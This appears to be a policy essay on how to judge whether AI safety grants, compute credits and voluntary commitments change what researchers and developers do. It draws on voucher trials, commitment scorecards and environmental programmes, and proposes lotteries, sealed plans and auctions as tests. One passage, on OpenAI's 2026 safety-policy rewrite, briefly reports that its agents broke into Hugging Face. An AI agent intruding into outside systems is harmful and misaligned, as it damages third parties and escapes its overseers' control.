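*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) provides some evidence about how much compute matters for research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46. Institutions with more GPUs had only slightly more citations. Citations were more strongly linked to total processing power, which also accounts for the speed of the chips.

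These correlations do not show what would happen if a funder gave a typical team more compute, because institutions with powerful machines also tend to have more engineers and better-known researchers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. Citations are also a weak measure of whether research made AI safer.

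### 150 vouchers in Manchester

A randomised trial of a different kind of credit gives better evidence of cause and effect. Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, in *Assessing an experimental approach to industrial policy evaluation*, studied Creative Credits, a scheme for small and medium-sized companies in the Manchester area in 2009 and 2010. Each voucher paid £4,000 towards a project with a creative business, such as a web designer, that the company had not worked with before. The company had to add at least £1,000 of its own money and finish the project within five months. The scheme allocated 150 vouchers at random among 672 eligible applicants.

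Of the companies with vouchers, 96% went ahead with their projects, compared with 12% of the 301 control companies that answered the first survey. About one in eight of the voucher projects would therefore have happened within the five months anyway. However, interviews with a smaller group of companies suggested that the vouchers had often brought projects forward. One owner would otherwise have waited until later in the year to save up the money. Only a minority of those interviewed described projects that would never have happened without a voucher.

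Six months after the projects ended, companies with vouchers were significantly more likely than the control group to have introduced new products, services or processes in the previous half-year. There was also weaker evidence of faster sales growth. At 12 months, the researchers asked about the most recent half-year and found neither difference, though the early innovations may still have been in use. Companies with vouchers were also no more likely to plan future innovation or new partnerships. A Dutch voucher scheme had a similarly large effect on whether projects went ahead, but no lasting effect after 18 months.

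The later results are less certain because only 52% of the control group answered the final survey, compared with 78% of the voucher group. Bakhshi and colleagues found no systematic differences between the companies that stayed and those that dropped out. Many of the companies were also losing sales at the time, which distracted them from innovation.

A web design project is very different from an AI experiment, so the percentages may not carry over to compute credits. The change over time is more instructive, because an evaluator who checked only whether recipients had used their vouchers would have found an effect of 84 percentage points and missed that the gains in innovation did not last. If the UK's cloud pilot had about as many comparable losers as its 20 or so winners, comparing the two groups would easily detect a gap that large. But by the formula used for the Alignment Project's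 finalists, the smallest gap this comparison could reliably detect is 44 points, so it could easily miss an effect on results.

### A university group and a company with a cloud contract

£100,000 of credits adds very different amounts of compute depending on what the recipient planned to buy. Companies that commit to large purchases often pay less than the list price, so their planned budgets buy more compute. The last column assumes that recipients use all their credits and spend none of the money this frees on compute.

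| Recipient | Planned compute budget | What it would buy at list price | Compute added by the credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | £5,000 | £5,000 | £95,000 |
| Team paying list price | £70,000 | £70,000 | £30,000 |
| Company with a 30% discount | £70,000 | £100,000 | £0 |
| Frontier developer with a 30% discount | £70 million | £100 million | £0 |

For both companies, the credits are equivalent to a £70,000 cash gift. A company that has already paid for a year's computing cannot get that money back, so the credits may add to its total computing in the first year, but it can buy less when it renews the contract. Free computing from the UK government's open access call can cover up to 70% of project costs for a small company doing industrial research, and up to 35% for a medium-sized one developing a product. The company must pay the rest, but it might have planned to spend that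 money anyway.

The case for credits is stronger for university groups. Credits worth £5 million would pay for many experiments on existing models, including some that few academics could otherwise afford, but not for frontier-scale training. At £2.50 per GPU-hour, £5 million buys 2 million hours. If each GPU performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, that is roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the training compute at which California's safety law starts to apply.

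Academics also need people who can run large experiments. Applicants to the open access call are asked to show that they have used GPUs before, which helps avoid waste but counts against newcomers, whose work the compute might change most. Newcomers can start with a smaller award, such as the 10,000 GPU-hours over three months described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The UK government also offers cloud pilot recipients help from research software engineers. For a group with no such engineer, £100,000 of credits may add less research than £70,000 in cash to hire one.

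## Did voluntary commitments make developers do anything new?

Grants and compute credits leave a record of what a developer received, but a voluntary commitment may leave no record beyond a signature. A company that does what it promised has complied with its commitment, but the commitment is additional only if the company acted because of the promise.

Suppose four companies each promise a government that they will run 12 tests a year for dangerous abilities.

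| Company | Tests it would have run anyway | Tests it ran | Kept its promise? | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | Yes | 0 |
| B | 4 | 12 | Yes | +8 |
| C | 4 | 9 | No | +5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | No | 0 |

An auditor who checked only compliance would praise company A, which keeps its promise without changing anything, and criticise company C, which breaks its promise but does five more tests than it otherwise would have. To work out the last column, the auditor would also need the second column, which nobody can observe.

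### Sixteen companies and 30 indicators

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft and to help users recognise AI-generated images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024, but nobody set up a system to monitor what the companies did.

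Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in material that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

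The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores partly measure openness. A company with excellent security gets zero if it publishes nothing about it, even though some secrecy is sensible. Other points were too easy to get. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many of them had no models that produced either.

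The scores cannot show what the commitments changed, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed. The average would have risen by only eight points if it was 45% in mid-2023, or by 33 points if it was 20%, though other pressures could account for some or all of that larger rise. Wang and colleagues also searched for actions from the start of 2023 onward, so a company could earn points for something it did months before signing.

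Companies would clearly have done some of these things anyway. All 16 published what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since buyers want to know. Six of the eight companies that make image or audio models help run an industry group, founded in 2021, on labelling standards.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the first group's existing practices.

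Sharing non-public information with the government is the strongest candidate for a real change. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met this indicator, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They could not have done this without a government body to work with. But the institute may have contributed more to the change than the commitments did, because the other 14 companies had signed the same commitments and had no such agreement.

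Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for example six months after signing, what they have done to meet each commitment. The report should help show what they changed because they signed. A company could still exaggerate, but it would have to name particular changes, which outsiders could check against its earlier documents.

### Twelve safety policies and a deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework, which is a policy for handling severe risks from their models. They were to do so before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

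This commitment is easier to study than the White House ones because it had a deadline and called for a public document. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, counted 12 published policies in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that had not published one.

| Group | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
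| Published after it, by March 2025 | 9 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published between then and December 2025 | 0 | |
| Signed but had not published by December 2025 | 8 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM and Samsung are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. All three Chinese signatories are in the last row, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found.

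Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI followed later that year, so the commitments cannot have caused either company to publish. Google DeepMind's case is less clear because it dates its first version to 17 May 2024, four days before the governments announced the commitments. It may have known they were coming and timed its policy accordingly.

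The earlier pace of publication gives a rough baseline for the nine later policies. Three companies published policies in the eight months before Seoul. At that rate, about four more would have published by March 2025 and about seven by December. METR had counted all 12 policies by March, nine more than before Seoul, and the total did not rise afterwards.

| | By March 2025 | By December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
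| New policies since Seoul | 9 | 9 |
| Expected at the earlier pace | about 4 | about 7 |
| Difference | about 5 | about 2 |

This pattern suggests that the deadline led several companies to publish policies earlier. But a rate based on three companies is very uncertain, and companies might have sped up anyway as they saw rivals publish. Meta presented its framework as being in line with the commitments it had signed, which is some direct evidence of a link. For the largest developers, the deadline probably brought publication forward by about a year at most, because California's law has required them to publish a framework since January 2026.

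A company can also publish a policy that commits it to little. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the 12 policies, and for halting deployment in nine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so higher scores were possible. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its commitments.

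### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also meet its commitments by weakening them. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

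Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its policy had implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version drops this commitment and turns some future security standards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

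Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because the old policy let it relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They also wrote that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic delayed its next main training run, although no specific promise required it to. An evaluator who had used the February revision to predict Anthropic's conduct would have expected less caution. Changes in a policy's wording are therefore weak evidence of changes in conduct, whether they strengthen or weaken the policy.

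Other companies strengthened their policies. In April 2026, Google DeepMind began tracking some risks before they become severe and raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The second version of Meta's policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control over AI to the chemical, biological and cyber risks covered in the first.

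In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it had also paused some training, kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold and used more computing power to study how its models reason. Weeks earlier, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had since concluded that a forthcoming model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI said the changes were not simply a reaction to the break-in. None of the reasons for them was a new promise to a government, but if OpenAI had signed one in July, people would probably have given it some of the credit for the changes.

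### Ten points, not thirty

Difference-in-differences can remove some of this false credit, because incidents, new laws and public alarm often affect companies that did not sign as well as those that did:

effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (non-signatories after − non-signatories before)

Suppose an evaluator measures the share of new models that companies submit for outside testing. In the year after the commitments are signed, that share rises from 40% to 70% among signatories and from 20% to 40% among non-signatories. The signatories gained 30 points, but the non-signatories gained 20 without signing anything, so the estimated effect of signing is 30 − 20 = 10 points.

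The comparison assumes that without the commitment both groups would have risen by the same number of points, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but figures from before the signing can make it more or less plausible.

| | A year before signing | At signing | A year after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Non-signatories | 10% | 20% | 40% |
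| Gap | 10 points | 20 points | 30 points |

In this example, the gap grew by ten points in the year before anyone signed and by another ten in the year after. If it would have kept growing at that pace anyway, the commitment had no effect.

Early signatories may well be on a steeper path of this kind. A government usually invites the companies already most active on safety, and a company signs more readily if it already has the staff and budget to comply. In Wang and colleagues' data, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Four of the six founded the forum in July 2023, the same month they signed. These four were also among the biggest companies in the field, and both decisions may have reflected plans they had already made.

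The method can also understate an effect. If signatories' promises push non-signatories to improve too, the formula subtracts that improvement. Suppose ten of the non-signatories' 20 points came from copying signatories. Then non-signatories would have gained only ten points without the commitment, and the true effect on signatories would be 20 points, twice the estimate.

After the Seoul commitments, the share of signatories with a published policy rose from 3 of 20 (15%) to 12 of 20 (60%). METR's list includes only signatories, so as far as METR knows, the share of non-signatories with a policy stayed at zero. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of 45 percentage points. This may be too high, because companies that already intended to publish a policy had little reason not to sign, and several non-signatories may have had no such plans, with or without a summit.

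### What happened when polluters made promises

There is better evidence on voluntary environmental programmes, largely because US law has required many factories to report their toxic chemical releases every year since the late 1980s, whether or not they have joined a programme. Researchers can therefore compare members and non-members on the same measure over many years, but no equivalent data exist for AI safety.

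The US Environmental Protection Agency launched its 33/50 programme in 1991. It invited companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, and companies met the second goal a year early. But the agency measured progress from 1988, three years before the programme began, and it counted cuts by companies that had not joined.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, modelled which chemical companies joined the program and used that model to correct for differences between joiners and non-joiners. They found that joining led to a significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993.

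Later studies were less favourable. In *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, Gamper-Rabindran (2006) weighted releases by their danger to health and excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals because the law already required companies to phase them out. In several key industries, she then found no reduction among members that she could attribute to the programme. In offset terms, much of the apparent success had no regulatory surplus. In *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) concluded that members' releases had fallen because of an independent trend, as in the example of the steadily widening gap.

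Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry set up after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, did worse. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, after adjusting for each plant's size and type of business.

Companies with worse pollution problems may have been more eager to join. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used the characteristics of a company's other plants, chosen because they could influence whether the company joined without directly affecting the plant being studied. Across more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. One possible explanation is that membership protected companies from outside pressure. For most of that time,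 members did not have to let an outsider certify what they were doing.

The same two researchers found in a separate study that Responsible Care made industrial accidents less likely. An explosion at one plant damages the whole industry's reputation, so members all have a reason to prevent it, whereas routine pollution attracts less attention. AI commitments might likewise do more to prevent public incidents than to reduce harms that outsiders seldom notice.

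Climate pledges have also produced weak results. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) studied US electricity companies that joined a government programme called Climate Challenge in the 1990s. They modelled the decision to join early, late or not at all, then compared emissions. Overall, members did no better than non-members. Early joiners, who had been under more political pressure from the start, cut their emissions more than late joiners. Early signatories also did better in Wang and colleagues' study, but neither result shows that signing was the reason.

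Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, examined banks that had pledged to bring the emissions they finance down to net zero. They used detailed European loan records to compare how lending changed after the pledge at these banks and at banks that had not signed. The signatories did not cut lending to the polluting industries they had targeted any more than other banks did, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets.

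The chemical schemes covered hundreds of companies and well-understood pollutants, while AI commitments cover a few frontier developers and risks that are still hard to measure. But the programmes with weak results had better data, clearer targets and more time than any AI commitment has had. An evaluator should therefore assume that an AI commitment with no outside checks has had a small effect, unless there is evidence otherwise.

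### Norms, staff and drafts for later law

Defenders of commitments can reply that these comparisons measure the wrong effect. A public promise may change what everyone in an industry considers normal, which would raise standards among non-signatories too. It may also help employees who want more safety work. An engineer who asks for a delay to finish testing has a stronger case if the company has publicly promised that testing.

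Anthropic's experience offers some evidence that voluntary commitments led developers to do new things. Anthropic (2026) says its policy made safeguards a condition of launching new models and led it to develop better filters for content that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months, although Google DeepMind took eight. It also admits that some of its hopes for the policy were not met. The policy's thresholds did little to create agreement about risk, because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one.

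This is a company's favourable account of its own policy, but the filters exist, and internal records could show whether managers had refused to fund them before the policy required it. Even if they had, the change would be mostly due to a promise Anthropic made on its own initiative eight months before the Seoul summit. That would be evidence that promises can change what developers do, but not that governments need to negotiate them.

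The argument about later law has the best documentary support. Anthropic says that companies' safety policies helped to shape California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, as do Williams and Freund. If the Seoul commitments gave lawmakers nine more examples to work from, and this led to an earlier or stricter law, the effect could be much larger than any change at the companies that signed. An evaluator could look for this effect by comparing successive drafts of a law with the published policies and asking its drafters which policies they had used. But Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies, so lawmakers would have had something to copy without the Seoul commitments.

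The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and they may also have made those regulations seem less urgent. Once a law can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) says its main policy still includes practices that go beyond the law. An evaluator could compare OpenAI's two documents to see which of its promises are still voluntary.

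### A test that could start with the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments and ten companies signed that day, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak.

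The list of signatories has already changed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published a day later, adds the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories, and a company might join only after it has met the terms. An evaluator would therefore need to fix the list on a particular date and treat later signatories as a separate group.

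The nine most useful companies to compare all signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have since signed the Paris Call, while Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI were not listed as signatories. Comparing the two groups would therefore estimate what signing the Paris Call adds to the Seoul commitments.

Some of the promises would make poor outcomes to measure, because companies could keep them by carrying on as before.

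| Promise in the Paris Call | Could companies keep it without changing? | A more useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Support independent evaluation | Yes, because the text limits it to what is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | Days of access that outside testers get before each release |
| Be able to shut down models, including during training | Partly, as OpenAI had already paused training in August | Time taken to halt an internal model in a drill |
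| Share information on serious incidents | Partly, as laws already require some reports to authorities | Days between an incident and a warning to other companies |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | Probably not, because the format needs joint work | Share of new models with findings in the shared repository |

The last promise is the most likely to be additional. A company gains little by adopting a common format alone, so a government-backed agreement could lead companies to adopt one when they otherwise wouldn't. A common format would also let outsiders compare models directly.

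For each measure, the evaluator would collect figures for at least a year before November 2026 and a year or two afterwards. The earlier figures would show whether signatories were already improving faster. Many of these are in published model reports, and outside testers may have records of the rest. The declaration sets no deadlines, so the evaluator would have to choose the dates.

Even a clear result would leave some doubt. If signing had been random and had no effect, the five signatories would have a 1 in 126 chance of taking the top five places for improvement. Among the four companies closest to the frontier, the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both improve more than Google and Meta is one in six. But signing was not random, and other events have already affected the two groups differently. California sued OpenAI a week after the meeting, and Anthropic announced its training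 delay two weeks after that. Google plans to set up a safety standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic, which could raise Google's standards too and hide part of any effect of signing.

Mistral AI may be the most informative case. It promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so by METR's December 2025 count, ten months after the deadline. If it publishes one soon, the evaluator would have to establish whether the Paris Call or Mistral's duties under European law prompted it to.

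## How could a funder build a credible test into its next programme?

A funder can avoid losing much of the evidence on whether its grants were additional by preparing the test before it invites applications. If it waits until the grants have ended, rejected applicants will have moved on, companies will have rewritten their budgets, and people will remember their old plans in the light of what happened next. Stafford (2026), in *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders*, reserves the word "experiment" for a study with a design that can separate cause from coincidence, an outcome and analysis plan declared in advance, and a promise to share the results "regardless of outcome".

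### Five steps, starting before the call

The funder first chooses one main outcome and defines how to measure it. An earlier lottery shows why this choice matters. In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots among shortlisted medical researchers, and a later study followed 88 winners and losers for an average of 3.8 years. According to HERC, an Oxford health economics centre whose researchers took part in the study, winners published 5% fewer papers than losers, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 33% fewer to 39% more. Philip Clarke, one of the study's researchers, called the results inconclusive. Even in a larger sample, the number of papers would be a poor measure of additionality, because researchers who lose one grant go on publishing other work.

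The Dutch government also used a lottery to allocate vouchers that small companies could spend on research by public institutes. Each was worth €7,500, according to Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials. In *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?*, Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg (2006) got a clearer answer by asking the narrower question of whether the company commissioned a project. They found that of every ten vouchers, eight paid for a project that the company would not otherwise have commissioned, one paid for a project it would have commissioned anyway, and one went unused. For a safety grant, a similar question is whether the team ran the main experiment in its application and published the result by a set date.

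Next, the funder records the baseline before making any award. Each applicant submits its current budget and the names of staff already working on the project and of other funders it has approached. Czarnitzki recommends that agencies keep dates, costs and reviewers' scores, ideally for unsuccessful applications too.

The funder then creates a comparison group, at random if possible, and follows everyone in it. Surveys alone may not be enough. When Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen (2007) went back to the Dutch companies, half of those with a 2004 voucher did not respond. Following only the rejected applicants who apply again would also mislead. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that rejected researchers who reapplied had more citations than those who had won first time, probably because people whose work was going well were more likely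 to try again. A later Dutch study linked existing data on all the voucher applicants, according to Innovation Growth Lab. A safety funder could do the same by making consent to follow-up a condition of applying.

Last, the funder publishes the result whatever it shows. The call for applications should give a publication date, and the evaluators' contract should let them publish without the funder's approval. Czarnitzki advises choosing evaluators with no conflict of interest and writing the evaluation plan before the scheme starts.

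### Drawing lots among near-equal proposals

For grants, a partial lottery gives the strongest comparison. Reviewers score proposals as usual, then the funder accepts the best, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest. Because only chance decides who wins in this middle group, evaluators can calculate how large a later difference between winners and losers luck alone could produce.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has allocated its small research grants partly by lottery since 2022. About 60% of applications pass a quality check and enter the draw. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. The academy has extended the trial to 2028 because its grants last up to two years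 and the original three-year trial was too short to show their results. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), its chief executive also said that rejected applicants were more accepting of the outcome. These findings don't show whether the grants led to work that would not have happened otherwise, but every round leaves a comparable group of unsuccessful applicants whom evaluators can follow.

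Some doubt that lotteries are a good way to choose research. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* concluded from simulations and trials that the evidence was insufficient to call them a highly effective funding tool. Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*, argues that even a gap of 0.2 marks suggests some difference in quality. These objections concern the use of lotteries to choose projects rather than to measure what grants achieve, but a lottery that funded much worse research would be an expensive way to measure grants' effects.

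How much quality a funder loses by drawing lots depends on how many proposals enter the draw. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) studied 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine-learning conference. Choosing extra papers by average review score would have picked work that was later cited more than work drawn by lot from all the rejected papers. However, scores near a cut-off are less reliable. In an Australian study that Wang cites, 59% of funded grants would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. A draw limited to near-equal proposals should therefore lose little quality. It also reduces the risk of rejecting a proposal that is clearly better than a winner, a problem that *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) identifies in lotteries among all proposals above a threshold.

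Even when a lottery is limited to a narrow band of scores, a small change in score can matter a lot at the edges of the band. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found in real review data that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They propose chances that rise gradually with the score. Evaluators can still use such a lottery if they give more weight to applicants whose result was less likely. Among ten teams that each have an 80% chance of winning, only about two lose, so each loser has to represent five teams, which makes the estimate less precise.

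Small lotteries can also miss moderate effects. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* that a trial would need 132 funded projects in each of two groups to have a 90% chance of detecting a moderate effect. Their example compares lotteries with panels as ways of choosing projects, and one large funder would need 7.3 years to allocate enough grants for it. A test of additionality needs about half as many grants, because the unfunded teams form one of the groups.

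Applicants could game a lottery by entering several versions of one project, and panel members could score a favourite above the band. The funder can allow one entry per team, lock the scores before setting the band and have an outside body make the draw. It should also bar losing projects from the next round or two, so that teams have no reason to postpone their work and try again. If a funder will not draw lots, regression discontinuity is the next best choice, but it needs many more applicants.

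### Random order in the queue for compute

When demand for computing power exceeds supply, some teams have to wait. A funder can use the wait as a test by drawing lots for the order in which teams get access. This is easier to defend than a lottery that leaves the losers with nothing, because every eligible team eventually gets a turn.

Suppose 60 teams qualify, and the funder randomly picks 30 to start in January and has the rest start in July. From January to June, the funder compares how much computing the two groups use from all sources and how many experiments they finish. The early group uses an average of 5,000 GPU-hours a month and the waiting group uses 600, so the scheme seems to add 4,400 GPU-hours a month.

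But waiting teams may stop buying computing because they know that free access is coming, which would make the programme's effect look larger than it is. The funder should therefore collect six months of bills with each application to see how much teams were buying before the draw. If the waiting teams used 1,000 GPU-hours a month before the draw, 400 of the apparent monthly difference of 4,400 may come from postponed purchases, and 4,000 is a safer estimate. The funder should also let teams with urgent work go first and leave them out of the comparison.

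A funder needs to check that it can legally draw lots. According to the economics magazine ESB, Dutch rules at the time allowed the ministry to do so only if one day's applications exceeded the available budget. The voucher scheme met this condition because demand was far higher than expected. In the UK, the ballot planned for the cloud computing pilot could provide a similar comparison if the scheme is heavily oversubscribed.

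### Sealed plans for voluntary commitments

A government can't randomly choose which frontier developers sign a commitment, but it can ask each for a better baseline. Before negotiations begin, the company gives its safety budget, hiring plans and testing schedule to an independent auditor, who keeps them confidential. A year after the company signs, the auditor compares these plans with what the company did.

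Suppose the sealed plan lists 12 tests for dangerous abilities and the company runs 20. In earlier years it ran 25% more tests than it had planned, so the auditor would have expected 15 without the commitment. The auditor can look in the company's records for an explanation of the other five and publish the conclusion without revealing the plan.

A company that wants credit for its promises has a reason to lodge a plan that understates what it already intends to do. The auditor should therefore ask for the budget that the board approved, not a forecast written for the government, and check it against job advertisements and contracts for computing power. Companies should also lodge their plans every year, whether or not a commitment is under discussion. For example, an auditor with a plan from October 2026 could have checked whether Anthropic already intended the training delay it announced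 at the end of November.

The plans of companies that don't sign would be just as useful, since they would show how far the whole industry had departed from its intentions. But those companies have little reason to share them unless the law requires it or they want public money for something else.

### Bidding for the smallest subsidy

In a reverse auction, applicants compete by naming the smallest subsidy they would accept. Suppose a government wants three companies to give outside testers a month's access to their models.

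| Company | Extra cost of giving access |
|---|---|
| A, which would do it anyway | £0 |
| B | £0.2m |
| C | £0.4m |
| D | £0.7m |
| E | £1m |

A flat grant of £1 million each would cost £3 million. In an auction, the government could instead pay every winner the lowest losing bid. Each company then does best by bidding its true cost, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. A, B and C win and get £0.7 million each, or £2.1 million in total. If the government paid winners what they bid, A would have no reason to bid zero and would try to guess the highest bid that could still win.

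The auction limits overpayment but doesn't remove deadweight, because companies that would do the work anyway can bid lowest and so tend to win. If a sealed plan showed that A already intended to give access, the government could exclude A. B, C and D would then win at £1 million each. The total payment would rise to £3 million, but the cost of each additional month of access would fall from £1.05 million to £1 million.

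Müller and Kramer (2020) recommended this kind of auction in a paper for KfW, Germany's state development bank, with a disclaimer that the views were their own. They studied GET FiT, a scheme in Uganda that supported small renewable power projects partly by topping up the price paid for their electricity. The scheme helped attract $453 million of private capital. But a study of the projects' expected returns found that only eight of 14 small hydropower plants met the test for additionality, and some could have managed with a smaller top-up. Müller and Kramer concluded that an auction won by the company needing the lowest subsidy would have been more efficient.

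An auction would probably have saved money in Uganda, though the six plants that failed the test might well have been among the winners. The study also relied on rates of return, which misled the reviewers of many carbon projects. Electricity is much easier to auction than research, because a unit from one plant is as good as a unit from another, whereas a research team could win by promising a cheaper but worse study. Auctions therefore suit tasks that a funder can specify precisely, such as repeating a published test on ten models. They also need enough bidders to make collusion difficult, so they are better suited to universities and start-ups.

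### Tracking independent rediscovery

Lotteries and queues can show that a team did something new, but not whether a developer would soon have produced the same result. To test system additionality, a funder could log every result it pays for and define, at the time of the award, what would count as an equivalent result from a developer. For three years after publication, two experts would search for an equivalent every six months. If they found one, they would record how many months after the funded result it appeared and when the developer had started work on it.

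| What the experts find | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A developer had already started and publishes an equivalent five months later | The grant brought the result forward by about five months |
| A developer starts after reading the funded result | The result was useful, but this does not show what would have happened without it |
| A developer drops a similar project after reading the result | It might have produced an equivalent, perhaps by the date in its plan |
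| No equivalent appears within three years | The grant probably gained at least three years, unless a developer kept its work secret |

Independent rediscovery is common enough to be worth searching for. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) used citation patterns to look for papers that had replaced the same earlier work, and found that breakthroughs often came in groups. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s. Li and colleagues argue that funding affects how and when breakthroughs happen more than whether they do. But they studied highly cited papers, so their findings may not apply to ordinary grant results.

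Software can help find possible simultaneous discoveries, but people have to check them. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that 64 of 80 papers examined were simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those cases, the same authors had spread their findings over several papers, which would not help a funder judge what a developer would have done anyway.

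The best model for such a log comes from structural biology, where researchers deposit the shapes of proteins in a shared database before publication. The database keeps each deposit hidden, usually for two to six months, so researchers can use its records to identify when two teams finished the same work without knowing about each other. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races, involving about 5% of projects. The count excludes teams that gave up or changed course before depositing. Teams beaten between starting experiments and depositing often broadened their projects, so their eventual papers were less like the winner's.

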